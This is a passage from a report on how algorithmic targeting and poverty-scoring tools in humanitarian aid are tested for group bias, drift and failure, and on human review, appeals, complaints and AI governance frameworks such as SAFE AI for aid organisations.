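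Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three fairness conditions. Applied to aid, the conditions are that scores are calibrated in each group, that people in need have the same average score in both groups, and that people not in need do too. They prove that all three can hold only if both groups have the same rate of need or the tool predicts perfectly. The example fails the second condition, because households in need have an average score of 68% if they are displaced and 50% if they are local. The result applies to any method of scoring, including a committee that scores families by hand.

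Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the error rates. Let p be the share of a group in need, E its exclusion error, I its inclusion error, and F the share of people not in need who receive aid anyway. Then:

F = p/(1 − p) × I/(1 − I) × (1 − E)

Suppose the agency wanted both exclusion and inclusion error to be 20% in each group. Among the displaced, p is 50%, so F would be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. Among local households, p is 32%, so F would be about 9%. A displaced family that doesn't need aid would be about twice as likely to get it as a similar local family. Chouldechova was writing about penalties, where this kind of error keeps the wrong person in prison longer. In aid, it gives a transfer to someone who doesn't need it, and excluding someone who does need it is more harmful.

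Aid agencies cannot realistically expect a model to predict poverty perfectly. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) tested household poverty models in nine African countries using R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect score. The models scored from about 0.12 in Ethiopia to 0.50 in Burkina Faso, and a machine-learning method did little better than ordinary regression.

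### Which test fits aid according to need

The humanitarian principle of impartiality requires aid to be given according to need alone, which rules out equal selection rates as a goal. In the example, equal selection rates would take 150 transfers from displaced families who probably need them, because the two groups are the same size. A difference in selection rates is still worth investigating when there is good reason to think two groups are equally in need.

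Exclusion error by group most closely matches the principle, since a family's chance of being missed shouldn't depend on whether it is displaced. Testers should compare households with similar levels of need, because a group of mostly destitute families will usually show lower exclusion error than a group just below the line, even if the tool treats both correctly.

Agencies should use the test to find problems rather than to set quotas, because moving the cut-offs until the errors match would leave more families in need without aid. They would do better to find out what distinguishes the 160 local households in need from the 640 others with the same score, perhaps by asking about illness or debt. Calibration is worth checking first, because aid goes to the wrong people if the same score means different things in different groups. But the first row of the table shows that a calibrated score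 can still leave out half of the local families in need.

### Towns and villages in satellite maps

Urban-rural bias is among the better-studied biases in poverty maps. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, matched survey data with satellite images in ten countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines. In each country they trained a model on three-quarters of the areas and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits.

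The predicted and surveyed rankings were similar across whole countries, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was much lower within towns or within the countryside, and sometimes within both. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from villages, which are poorer on average. In simulated aid programmes for the poorest 20% of areas, the maps found 54–71% of the right areas nationwide, but 46–65% when the programme covered only towns. An agency working in one city therefore shouldn't rely on a map's national accuracy.

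In national programmes, the maps gave rural areas in eight of the countries 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than survey data would have. Models tend to pull predictions towards the average, which makes the poorest villages look less poor. In the Philippines and the United States, the maps gave rural areas 2 to 3 points too much. The models there seem to have treated built-up land as a sign of wealth and missed poor people in towns.

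Aiken and colleagues could largely correct this by setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas, but only when they knew for certain which areas were urban. Guessing which were urban from the same satellite images didn't help, so the method may be of little use for a displacement camp that has grown into a town since the last census.

The Sri Lankan study found larger regional differences. Algama and colleagues left out one province at a time, trained the model on the other eight and tested how well it identified the poorest quarter of divisions in the omitted province. Exclusion error was 6% in Western Province, which includes the most urban part of the country, and 54% in Northern Province, which suffered years of conflict. The study doesn't establish why. The data are from 2012 and 2013, and nobody used the map to allocate aid, but the result gives reason for caution to agencies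 that want a map because they can't survey a war zone.

Models based on household surveys are also more accurate for some groups than others. *Disaggregating Imputed Poverty Estimates by Population Groups* (Dang, Kilic and Abanokova, 2026) used 18 surveys from Malawi, Nigeria, Tanzania and Vietnam and found that the accuracy of estimated poverty rates differed by up to 10 percentage points between groups. Adding 1,000 households to the newer survey raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, so closing such a gap with a larger sample would take many more households.

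### A flood-aid model for Bangladesh

Some researchers try to remove bias during training. In *Toward Equitable Recovery* (December 2025), Yesmin and Akter presented a model for ranking subdistricts after the 2022 floods in Bangladesh. They had data on 87 subdistricts in 11 districts, and used 70 to train the model and 17 to test it.

The model has two parts. One predicts the damage in a subdistrict, and the other predicts which district it belongs to. Both parts use the same internal summary of the data. Training adjusts this summary so that the first part does well and the second does badly. The aim is a damage prediction that doesn't depend on the district.

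The researchers compared the new model with an ordinary one. The largest gap between two districts' average predicted damage, which they call the statistical parity difference, fell by 41.6%, from $6.54 million to $3.82 million. R² fell only slightly, from 0.811 to 0.784. The new model gave 12 of the 17 test subdistricts (70.6%) a significantly different rank.

Whether these changes are improvements depends on how true need is measured. This study used economic damage in dollars, so a flood that ruins one $5,000 shop counts as worse than one that destroys ten families' $300 huts. Yesmin and Akter partly allow for this by basing 60% of the final priority score on predicted damage and 40% on a measure of vulnerability that includes poverty and housing, but they tested accuracy against damage alone.

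A smaller parity gap is also a doubtful goal when floods hit some districts much harder than others. If average damage is $12 million in one district and $4 million in another, a model that predicts $8 million for both has no parity gap but is wrong by $4 million in each. In 2022, water covered 94% of Sunamganj district, so a model should predict more damage there than in less flooded districts.

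The improved predictions in the haor, a low-lying wetland region that includes Sunamganj, are better evidence for the method. The average error there fell from $3.50 million to $2.89 million. Outside the haor it rose from $2.12 million to $2.89 million, which the researchers call intentional. With the two errors equal, the regional gap should have disappeared, yet the paper's main results report a reduction of only 43.2%. The paper also gives total damage as $405.5 million, although its average of $8.14 million across 87 subdistricts comes to about $708 million.

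The 17 test subdistricts are spread over 11 districts, so most district averages must be based on only one or two subdistricts. The model's data also include no record of past aid, so the study can't show that the method corrects past neglect, though the researchers suggest it does. Nobody has used the model to distribute aid. An agency could try the technique in a trial, but it would first have to find a better measure of need than the value of lost property.

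### How quickly a formula goes out of date

A tool that passes every test at launch will lose accuracy as conditions diverge from those in its original data, a process called model drift. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) measured this for proxy means tests, using national surveys from four African countries over ten years. With current data, exclusion and inclusion errors averaged 42.4%, and they grew by an average of 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. At these rates, in a district with 3,000 eligible households and 3,000 places in the aid program, a new formula would miss 1,272 eligible households and a five-year-old one would miss about 1,527.

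Part of this loss comes from old household records. A family may have sold its cow since the agency recorded it. The rest comes from the formula. For instance, owning a cow may no longer predict as well what a family can afford. Aiken and colleagues found that ageing records caused about three times as much of the loss as the ageing formula. An agency that refits its formula but keeps its old household list therefore fixes only the smaller part. The researchers recommend that most programmes update both every one to three years, whereas a typical programme updates its data only every five to eight years.

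Drift can also change which method is best. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) found that in Burkina Faso, a proxy means test initially identified poor households 14% more accurately than communities did, but communities later became more accurate. According to *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022), communities were ahead after one year, partly because they gave more weight to traits that predicted future poverty. The comparison in Cox's Bazar, where the formula beat the neighbours by a wide margin, tested both methods only on current poverty.

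*Shooting a Moving Target Choosing Targeting Tools for Social Programs* points out that proxy means tests predict a household's lasting income, so even updating the data may not reveal that someone has just lost a job.

### When a crisis breaks the model

A war or a collapse in wages can make a model inaccurate within months. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* describes models that estimate national poverty from traits such as housing and education. In Afghanistan, poverty rose from 38.3% in 2011–12 to 54.5% in 2016–17, but these models estimated the later figure at between 34% and 43%. People had become poorer without a change in their housing or education. More complex algorithms also underestimated poverty.

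Adding questions whose answers change quickly, such as whether a household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week, brought a simple regression's estimate of the national poverty rate to 53.3%. In Rwanda, where living standards were rising, the models estimated the national rate well without such questions. A shock that hurt everyone equally would change the national rate but not the ranking of households. Wars rarely affect everyone equally, so a list of the neediest families drawn up before the fighting is also likely to be wrong.

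A model based on phone data can become less accurate over time, even though the data change quickly. *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed 505 people in Haiti between 2018 and 2021. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was weak at the start, at 0.438, and fell to 0.366. The pandemic had changed how people used their phones, and more of them were calling through internet apps, which leave less information in the operator's records.

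The Haitian study also shows how a check can miss the people most at risk. The researchers matched 1,129 people to phone records in 2018 but could follow only 505 of them to 2021, and richer and better-educated households were more likely to remain. In the larger group, the model could barely rank rural people. Its correlation was 0.037 for them, against 0.372 for urban people, though the rural figure is based on only 124 people. An agency that checked its tool by phoning the people it could still reach would overestimate how well the tool worked.

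### Fresh surveys, retraining and stopping

The most dependable check after launch is a new survey of randomly chosen households. It has to include households the tool rejected and households missing from the agency's records, since visits to recipients can reveal only households that were wrongly included. Interviewers should measure need directly and shouldn't know the tool's scores. The agency can then compare the survey results with the tool's choices for each group.

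An agency should decide in advance what will prompt a review of its model. The simplest rule is a fixed schedule, and every one to three years is reasonable for a proxy means test in a stable country. In an emergency, events matter more than the schedule, and a new front line, a mass displacement or a doubling of food prices should prompt a quick survey before the next list goes out. The agency should also set a threshold for survey results that triggers a review, such as a gap of 20 percentage points in exclusion error between two groups.

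Retraining doesn't always improve a model. In Haiti, a model trained on the newer data had a correlation of 0.318 with wealth in 2021, lower than the old model's 0.366, although the paper's abstract suggests the opposite. A World Bank (2026) contest to predict poverty drew more than 500 valid solutions. Entrants could test their models on pre-pandemic data, but the final ranking used data from 2022. Nearly half the entrants failed to choose their own best model, as the World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* reports, and many models implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. An agency should run the old and new versions on the same fresh households and replace the old one only if the new one does better, including for the groups the old one had been failing.

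An agency can stop using a tool more easily if it already has a fallback, such as a simple rule or equal shares for everyone in the worst-hit areas. Without one, managers whose next distribution is a few days away will be tempted to keep using a tool they know is failing.

### A minimum test without a data scientist

A small team can run a useful test with a questionnaire and a spreadsheet. Suppose the team wants to compare displaced and local families, and expects about 40% of each group to qualify for aid.

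1. Before collecting data, write down who qualifies, which groups to compare and what result would stop the tool.
2. List the places with no recent data, and include some of them in the test.
3. Choose 125 households at random from each group, for instance by visiting every tenth dwelling. Don't use the tool's own list.
4. Ask each household about recent meals, income and debts, and decide whether it qualifies before looking up its score.
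5. For each group, divide the number of qualifying households that the tool left out by the number that qualify.
6. Apply a simple rule, such as "a child under two and no adult in work", to the same 250 households. If it would pick more households than the agency has places for, draw lots among them. Then compare how many qualifying households each method finds.

Four interviewers who each visit eight households a day would need about eight days to visit 250 households. The visits would cost $2,500 at $10 per household, which is what a consumption survey cost in southern Bangladesh.

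Suppose 50 households in each group qualify, and the tool left out 30 of the displaced families and 15 of the local ones. Exclusion error is 60% for displaced families and 30% for local ones. With samples this small, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points, but a gap of 30 is probably real. The team should stop using the tool for displaced families until it finds the cause. A gap of 10 points could be due to chance, and the team would need about 200 qualifying households in each group to tell. If the simple rule does as well as the tool with the same number of places, the team can drop the tool.

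## Human review, explanation and complaints

A sample survey can show that a tool leaves out 60% of the displaced families who qualify, but it doesn't add them to the list. For that, a staff member has to notice a wrong result and correct it, or a family has to complain to someone who can correct it.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a fund's staff take three weeks to choose 12 countries. They have more than a working day for each, and they can phone agencies there to learn things that aren't in the index. The official who decides can change the recommendation, and the fund publishes its reasons.

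Suppose a field officer has to approve 6,000 names in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than five seconds for each. Her screen shows family size and housing, which the model has already used, and the model's score, so she would have little basis for disagreeing even if she had a week. If the system lets her remove names but not add them, she can correct only inclusion errors. If she has to write to her supervisor each time she disagrees, she will usually accept the model's choice. Her signature then makes the list look reviewed but doesn't make it more accurate.

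To review a model's results properly, a person needs time, information that the model lacks, the power to change a result in either direction, and a record of her reasons that others can examine. With only one day, the officer would learn more by visiting a random sample of households, some on the list and some not. In four countries, including Nigeria and South Sudan, WFP recommends checking a sample of the selected households and repeating the whole scoring if more than 10 to 20% don't qualify. The outside team that evaluated targeting for WFP (2026) could not confirm that these checks had taken place.

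### How staff use a score

The best field evidence on human review comes from child protection in the United States, where staff also have to ration visits. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. They needed a supervisor's approval to leave the most serious cases uninvestigated. A technical fault fed the model false zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

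*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly labelled an investigation as mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases with that label.

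The workers could still open the records the model used, and they had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether staff hired later would do as well. The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without noticing the fault that caused the errors. If they had recorded their reasons, a manager who read fifty notes about family history missing from the score might have found the fault.

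In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in another American county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and could also consult a score for some reports chosen at random. Children in the cases with a score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall and did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score left them more time to consider recent changes in a family, and they may have picked children whom a visit would help rather than those at the highest risk.

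Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than they would have by following the score automatically, but this comparison is simulated because no group in the trial did that. The trial is also part of a research programme co-led by the tool's main developer. Still, it measured injuries, which matter more than whether staff agreed with the tool.

Overrides can also make decisions worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that Kentucky's judges at first adjusted to the tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. It also describes an experiment in which people relied heavily on a risk score without making more accurate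 decisions.

In laboratory experiments, expertise only partly protects people from being swayed by AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that AI recommendations made people say yes on weaker evidence. Experts told cases apart better than novices did, but their standard of evidence fell just as much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more reassuring about people at work. Nine of the studies it covers found excessive deference to AI and four did not. All four tested specialists on their own kind of task, and deference was much weaker in the other studies that did this.

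Many of the studies that found people deferring strongly to automated advice used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. A field officer who has to approve 6,000 names before the trucks leave also has a reason to hurry.

### Checking the overrides

When the number of places is fixed, each override gives one family's place to another, so an agency can measure whether overrides help. Suppose officers replace 100 families on the list with 100 others, and visitors later find that 70 of the added families qualify, compared with 50 of those removed. The overrides have brought aid to 20 more eligible families. If only 40 of the added families qualify, ten fewer eligible families receive aid because of the overrides.

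A manager should also compare overrides across groups, as researchers did in Kentucky. If officers reinstate 10% of rejected local families but only 4% of displaced families with similar scores, the manager needs to find out why. The officers may know the local families better, or may be doing favours for them.

Agreeing with the tool's recommendation and disagreeing with it should take the same effort. An officer could pick a reason from a short list in either case, and a second person could approve any change that benefits someone the officer knows. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria and South Sudan, WFP has begun to have one partner select families, another register them and a third distribute the aid. This makes it harder for one organisation to put its friends on the list, but it costs more, and country offices apply it inconsistently.

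### What an explanation must contain

The family in the earlier example scored 54, above the cut-off of 50, because of its car. A useful notice would let the family act without understanding regression. It would say, "Your score is 54 and the limit is 50. Our records show a car, which added 9 points. If you have sold it, bring proof to the help desk by 30 June."

If a family loses its aid only because a budget cut lowered the cut-off, the notice should say so. Otherwise the family may spend weeks trying to correct an accurate record.

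| Reader | What the explanation must contain | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Family | That a tool scored it, the facts on record, which of them counted against it, whether a budget cut changed the result, and how and when to appeal | Correct a wrong fact or report a change |
| Field officer | The age of the data, how close the family is to the cut-off, what the model can't see, and which groups it often misjudges | Decide whom to visit and whether to override |
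| Fund manager | What the model predicts, its errors by group, the places without data, how the ranking changes with other weights, and a count of overrides | Change the rule, move money or stop using the tool |

Many recipients get much less than this. In Jordan, WFP's evaluators found the formula for refugees so complex that staff and partners could not explain its results. In surveys across WFP's operations, more than 90% of respondents did not know how long their aid would last. In *Community-in-the-loop*, McElhinney argues that people have a right to know when AI materially influences a decision about them, and should help design and oversee such systems. She heads the CDAC Network, which works on communication with people in crises.

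*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for focusing mostly on whether the official using a tool still exercises good judgement. An official could do so and still leave the affected person unable to understand or question the result.

### Does publishing the formula invite cheating?

Agencies keep their weights secret because they fear gaming, and the best-known evidence for that concern comes from Colombia. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that the distribution of household scores developed a sharp break at the eligibility threshold at about the time the government gave the formula to local officials. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

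In Colombia, officials already had the formula, so publishing it would not have given them new information. It would have helped outsiders catch them manipulating scores. For example, if the cut-off is 50 and a town has 300 households scoring 49 but only 60 scoring 51, anyone who knows the rule can ask why.

Families respond to what they think counts towards eligibility. In Indonesia, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to a census of 25 million households, but only in randomly selected provinces. *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, reports that households in those provinces said they owned fewer televisions in a separate survey six months later. The difference then faded, and television sales did not change. Some people apparently hid their televisions for a while, but few went without one.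 The experiment tested the effect of adding questions, not of publishing the formula's weights, so it only partly addresses the fear that families will game a formula they can see.

Secrecy makes a formula harder to game. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers paid people to use their phones as a high earner would. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, but participants who didn't know the formula often did the opposite.

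Aid recipients also guess how they are scored, and they can lose food aid if they guess wrong. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where WFP keeps its scoring method from partners and communities, people changed their answers in ways that hurt their chances of getting aid. The evaluators concluded that secrecy made the process seem less fair and did not prevent manipulation.

An agency can publish its criteria, show each family its own record, and visit some of the households that only just qualify. It should also log every change to a record and who made it, since the Colombian case suggests that the people handling the data need checking at least as much as the families do.

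### From notice to correction

UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) sets out how appeals should work. The agencies tell each household its category three to six months before its aid changes. A household can appeal if it thinks its category is wrong, and again if its circumstances change. Households should have several ways to appeal. In the four countries described in the brief's annex, refugees used help desks much more than telephone helplines.

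A caseworker then checks the household's record, visiting if necessary. Both agencies have to approve a change of category, perhaps through a joint committee, and the household should get an answer within one month, or two at most. Ideally this happens before any aid stops, but in Uganda and Rwanda appeals opened only when the reduced distributions began, so a family could lose food while it waited.

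Refugees in Kenya had less warning than the brief recommends. WFP planned to tell them in July 2025 which category they were in and how to contest it. In August it limited food to the two neediest of four categories, according to WFP (2025). The food reached 512,887 people, or 69% of the refugees in the camps, which implies that about 230,000 got none. Refugee Law Initiative's *Rethinking refugee differentiated assistance model* (2025) reports, without giving numbers, that many desperately poor households were in the two categories without aid, while some better-off ones were classed as extremely vulnerable.

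Whether an appeal can succeed depends on the kind of mistake. If the family in the example has sold its car, the record is wrong, and a clerk can correct it and bring the score down to 45. UNHCR and WFP call this an implementation error. If the family still has the car but no fuel for it, the record is right and the error is in the formula, which the agencies call a design error. All four country processes focused on implementation errors, so the family without fuel would probably have lost its appeal.

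The brief says agencies should find design errors too, but its authors knew of no joint appeals process that reassessed households on anything beyond the existing criteria. They fear that too many families would ask for reassessment, so they suggest that staff and community representatives propose families instead. A family on bad terms with its representative might then have no way to be reassessed. Lebanon's process can add new criteria when appeals reveal a group that the formula misses, but it had made only limited use of the assessments and community feedback this requires.

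An agency could use each successful appeal to find similar cases. If 40 families win because the registry missed a disability, staff can look for the same omission in other households' records, including those that never appealed. The statistician should also reconsider how many points a car adds if 40 families lose their appeals because they own cars that don't run.

### How many people appeal, and how many succeed

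UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes* (2024) gives figures for three of the four in its annex of country examples. The percentages in the third and fifth columns refer to households that the agencies had not placed in the most vulnerable category.

| Country and period | Appeals | Share of households appealing | Appeals that succeeded | Share of households moved up |
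|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, first four months | 27,039 | 23% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rwanda, first six months | 1,926 | 16% | 71% | 11% |
| Mauritania, three weeks | 3,435 | 41% | 60% | 25% |

Most of the reported appeals succeeded, so many of the original records or lists must have been wrong. Some of Rwanda's appeals probably came from mistakes in preparing the distribution lists. The success rates don't measure how often the agencies were wrong about families that didn't appeal, and some of those families may not have known they could.

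Successful appeals cost money, so UNHCR and WFP advise setting aside a reserve before the process starts. In Mauritania, about 2,060 households moved to a higher category after appealing. Reviewing appeals also takes staff. Uganda recruited about 50 temporary workers, and planners assumed that a caseworker could process 80 to 100 appeals a month. At that rate, all 50 working only on appeals would have needed five to seven months to process those from the first four months.

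Publishing the criteria in full may reduce the work of handling appeals. Rwanda had done so and had the lowest share of appeals, while Uganda and Mauritania had released only summaries. UNHCR and WFP expect this pattern, because families that know the rules can check whether they qualify before appealing. But the three programmes differed in many other ways, including how long people had to appeal.

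WFP's evaluators found appeals inadequate in most operations. Many country offices fix the number of recipients in advance and reserve no places for people whose appeals succeed. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, displaced families who arrive after registration typically wait six months for the next round. In Jordan, some refugees regained their aid on appeal after a change of method in 2023, but the office did not have the same flexibility when it cut the list again in 2024. People who want to complain often go through local leaders, who may have helped choose the recipients.

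These obstacles make complaint statistics hard to interpret. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, complaints about wrongful exclusion fell from 21.8% of all feedback in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024. The evaluators attribute the fall to better targeting, but some people may also have stopped complaining because it didn't help.

### The broken hotline in Chad

An internal audit by WFP (2026) found that its targeting in Chad was well designed but its complaints system was poor. WFP spent $291.5 million there in 2025 and assisted about 3.2 million people. The auditors asked for no changes to the targeting, but they assessed its procedures and did not measure how often eligible people were wrongly left out. WFP had finished only the first stage of a new system for selecting refugees and others in the east by vulnerability, which it planned to introduce fully in 2026.

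The auditors rated the feedback system a high-priority problem. They rang the hotline three times in February 2026 and it did not work. About 37% of complaints in 2025 had come through the call centre. Staff were using two mobile numbers instead, but the auditors could not tell how well these worked. Only three of the call centre's five staff were present, and the office had no procedure for covering absences.

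Some complaints did get through, but staff sent allegations of fraud to management instead of to the person responsible for handling them. The office's records of such cases also did not match. WFP agreed to repair the hotline and correct the procedures by the end of 2026.

Corrections could also stall between agencies. WFP did not consistently tell UNHCR about births, deaths and absences it learned of at distributions, so UNHCR could not keep the refugee lists up to date. A family might report a new baby to WFP and still receive food for the old household size.

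WFP logged 2,851 complaints and other feedback cases in Chad in 2025, fewer than one for every 1,000 people it assisted. The appeals process in Mauritania received more cases than that in three weeks, from one camp and the villages around it. People there had just had their aid changed and been invited to object, so the two figures measure different things. Even so, Chad's low number is only weak evidence that people there were satisfied.

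### Should an algorithm ever have the final say?

World Vision's *In the Race for Achieving Aid Efficiency with AI* demands that no algorithm have the final say on whether a family receives aid. The charity illustrates the problem with Alifa, a ten-year-old whose family is not on the aid list. Nobody can tell her why, or how to appeal. Alifa is a composite of several documented experiences, so her story can't show how common such cases are.

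Requiring a person to approve every payment could do harm. Spending two minutes on each of the 23,434 households that WFP paid before the 2020 flood peak in Bangladesh would have taken 781 hours, or almost five working days for 20 staff. That would have used up most of the week gained by paying early, and two minutes is too short to learn much about a family.

The demand for human review is easier to defend if it applies only to refusals, because a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment. A tool could then approve payments by itself, but a family it turned down could ask a person to reconsider. Families that won their appeals would be paid from a reserve kept for that purpose, though the money might arrive too late to help them prepare for a flood.

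Staff also make refusals final without using an algorithm. The Bangladesh programme could pay only people with an account at one mobile-money company, so a reviewer would have needed another way to pay anyone else. World Vision recognises this wider problem when it asks for accessible ways to challenge decisions, rather than procedures that exist only on paper.

### When a whole district misses out

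An individual appeal can't help a family whose district ranked eleventh when the agency had money for ten. The family has no score of its own to dispute, and the help desk clerk, if there is one, can't move the district up the list.

A district council or local charity could complain on everyone's behalf if the agency published the ranking and the data behind it. Suppose the council finds that the agency assumed hunger in its hill villages matched the district average because assessors never visited them. The council could ask for a quick survey of those villages. A named official would have to answer by a set date, and a reserve fund would let the agency add the district without waiting for the next budget. The agency should also check other districts with unvisited villages, or the best-organised council will get aid ahead of places that are just as badly off.

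With regular updates, a council would know when new evidence could change the ranking. In Afghanistan, WFP has tried a system that scores more than 3,000 clusters of villages and updates the scores every quarter. In Nigeria, by contrast, the main hunger assessment leaves out areas beyond government control, where people may have the strongest case for a new survey but may be the least able to request one.

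Pooled funds have paid for shared feedback systems that could carry such complaints. The UN's emergency fund set aside $4.5 million for them in a 2023 allocation round and $4 million in a 2024 round. A review by independent consultants, summarised by CERF (2025), found that feedback had informed strategic decisions in Afghanistan and helped set priorities in north-west Syria and Venezuela. But most consultation took place after agencies had designed their projects, and many systems lacked evidence that anyone had acted on what people said. The consultants recommend that coordinating bodies document how feedback shapes their decisions. To help a district that misses out, such a record would need to include the requests officials turned down and why.

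## Governing these tools with few technical staff

Surveying rejected families, reviewing overrides and answering appeals all require staff who understand the tool. A large UN agency may have a team of analysts for this, but a charity with 40 employees may have one IT support person and may never have decided whether its staff can use AI.

### How many organisations have rules for AI

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports two surveys of aid workers. In mid-2025, about 22% of 2,539 respondents said their organisation had a formal AI policy. In January 2026, 23.3% of 1,729 respondents did, a rise small enough to be due to chance. In January, the share was 39% at UN agencies, 31% at international charities and 13% at local organisations, even though local organisations had the highest rate of daily AI use.

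These figures are rough because people chose whether to take part, and those who use AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. The surveys also count people rather than organisations, so if 50 employees of one UN agency respond, its policy counts 50 times. The gap between UN agencies and local organisations is wide enough that it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

The surveys also can't show how many allocation tools are in use. Most respondents used general products such as ChatGPT for writing, research and translation. Fewer than 10% used AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite images, which are closer to the tools that rank villages and predict floods. But a grants officer who asks ChatGPT which of 12 proposals is strongest is also using it to help allocate money, and the survey would record her only as a ChatGPT user.

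### Tools that nobody decided to adopt

Algorithms often enter aid organisations through updates and add-ons to software they already use, according to *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital rights group Access Now based on 70 interviews, two workshops and published research. An organisation may therefore have tools it doesn't know about and so can't check.

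Suppose a charity bought a database of its local partners three years ago, and an update adds a "reliability score" column. Staff start sorting by it when they choose whom to fund. Nobody has tested the score, because the charity stopped checking the database after buying it. Coppi argues that buying software mainly on price, as if it were a fixed object, gives little protection when the supplier keeps changing it.

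An organisation can adopt a tool under a free licence without even the first check, since there is no purchase for a manager to approve. It also has little room to negotiate. According to Coppi, most aid organisations depend on free licences for cloud and AI services, while a few large ones can afford to choose.

Staff bring in other tools themselves. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who uses a free drafting tool to write a report on people at risk. The text includes enough detail to identify and locate some of them, and the tool's terms let the supplier store it.

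Interviews can show how organisations come to use these tools, but not how often each route leads to harm. Still, Coppi suggests treating any outside software as possibly containing an algorithm, especially if nobody can audit it. This is practical because staff don't need to settle whether a product counts as AI. They can ask whether its output affects who gets aid, which takes no technical knowledge.

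### The SAFE AI framework

The guidance with the drafting-tool example is part of SAFE AI, a free set of procedures for aid organisations that use AI. CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory built it with UK government funding. One of its five authors now works for the ministry that paid for it, and two of the ministry's directors wrote a foreword urging other donors to adopt it.

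The current version of CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, 1.2, is dated August 2026. It has the same three risk tiers and four stages as version 1.1, which McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) set out in May. The times in the table are from version 1.1.

| Tier | What the AI does | Main requirements | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Gives internal advice that staff can easily reverse | First impact assessment and a short record | 1–2 days |
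| 2, enhanced | Shapes priorities, targeting or operations, with people overseeing it | Both impact assessments, a full record, technical tests and some involvement of affected people | 1–2 weeks |
| 3, high risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | The same, plus joint design with affected people, continuous monitoring and probably outside specialists | Varies |

The organisation first defines the problem and decides whether AI is a suitable answer. It then designs the system, builds or buys it, and finally puts it into use and monitors it. At the end of each stage, the organisation decides whether to continue.

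The impact assessment is a set of questions that staff from different departments discuss. In the first round, they have to describe the problem without mentioning AI, and say who could be hurt if the output is wrong and how those people could challenge it. The second round, for Tiers 2 and 3, covers the finished design, including which groups it might exclude and which of the supplier's claims nobody can check. Some answers should end the project, such as that the system could shut a group out of aid without anyone being able to detect it.

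Staff record the answers, test results and decisions in a document called the Transparency Card, which the organisation should publish before launch. The card names one person with the authority to pause, change or withdraw the tool. The team that builds the tool should not also approve it.

SAFE AI is voluntary and does not certify tools. It sets no minimum tests or accuracy thresholds, so an organisation could complete every form for a bad tool. If managers wrote down 60% as an acceptable exclusion error, the card would only record their decision. CDAC Network plans an independent audit service, but for now organisations check themselves.

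An organisation that applies the framework only to products sold as AI could also miss its riskiest tool. Jordan's poverty formula is a regression, yet it affects the incomes of far more people than most chatbots do.

### A charity that wants to score proposals

Suppose a charity with 40 employees gives small grants to local partners. Twice a year it receives 60 proposals and can fund 15. Two staff members each spend an hour reading every proposal, so a round takes 120 hours. The grants manager wants a language model to score all 60 so that staff can read only the top 30. This would save 60 hours a round, or 120 hours a year. The figures are invented, but many small funders face a similar problem.

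The charity starts with an inventory of tools that affect who gets money, supplies or staff. It includes features inside existing software, and it asks employees what they use on their own accounts. They will answer more honestly if the manager promises not to punish them. The new tool's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Language model from an outside supplier, with its version number |
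| Decision it affects | Which proposals staff read |
| People affected | Partners, and the families their projects would help |
| Data | Proposals, including budgets and names |
| Responsible owner | Programme director, with the finance manager as deputy |
| Tier | 2, to be reviewed after the trial |
| Fallback | Two people read every proposal |

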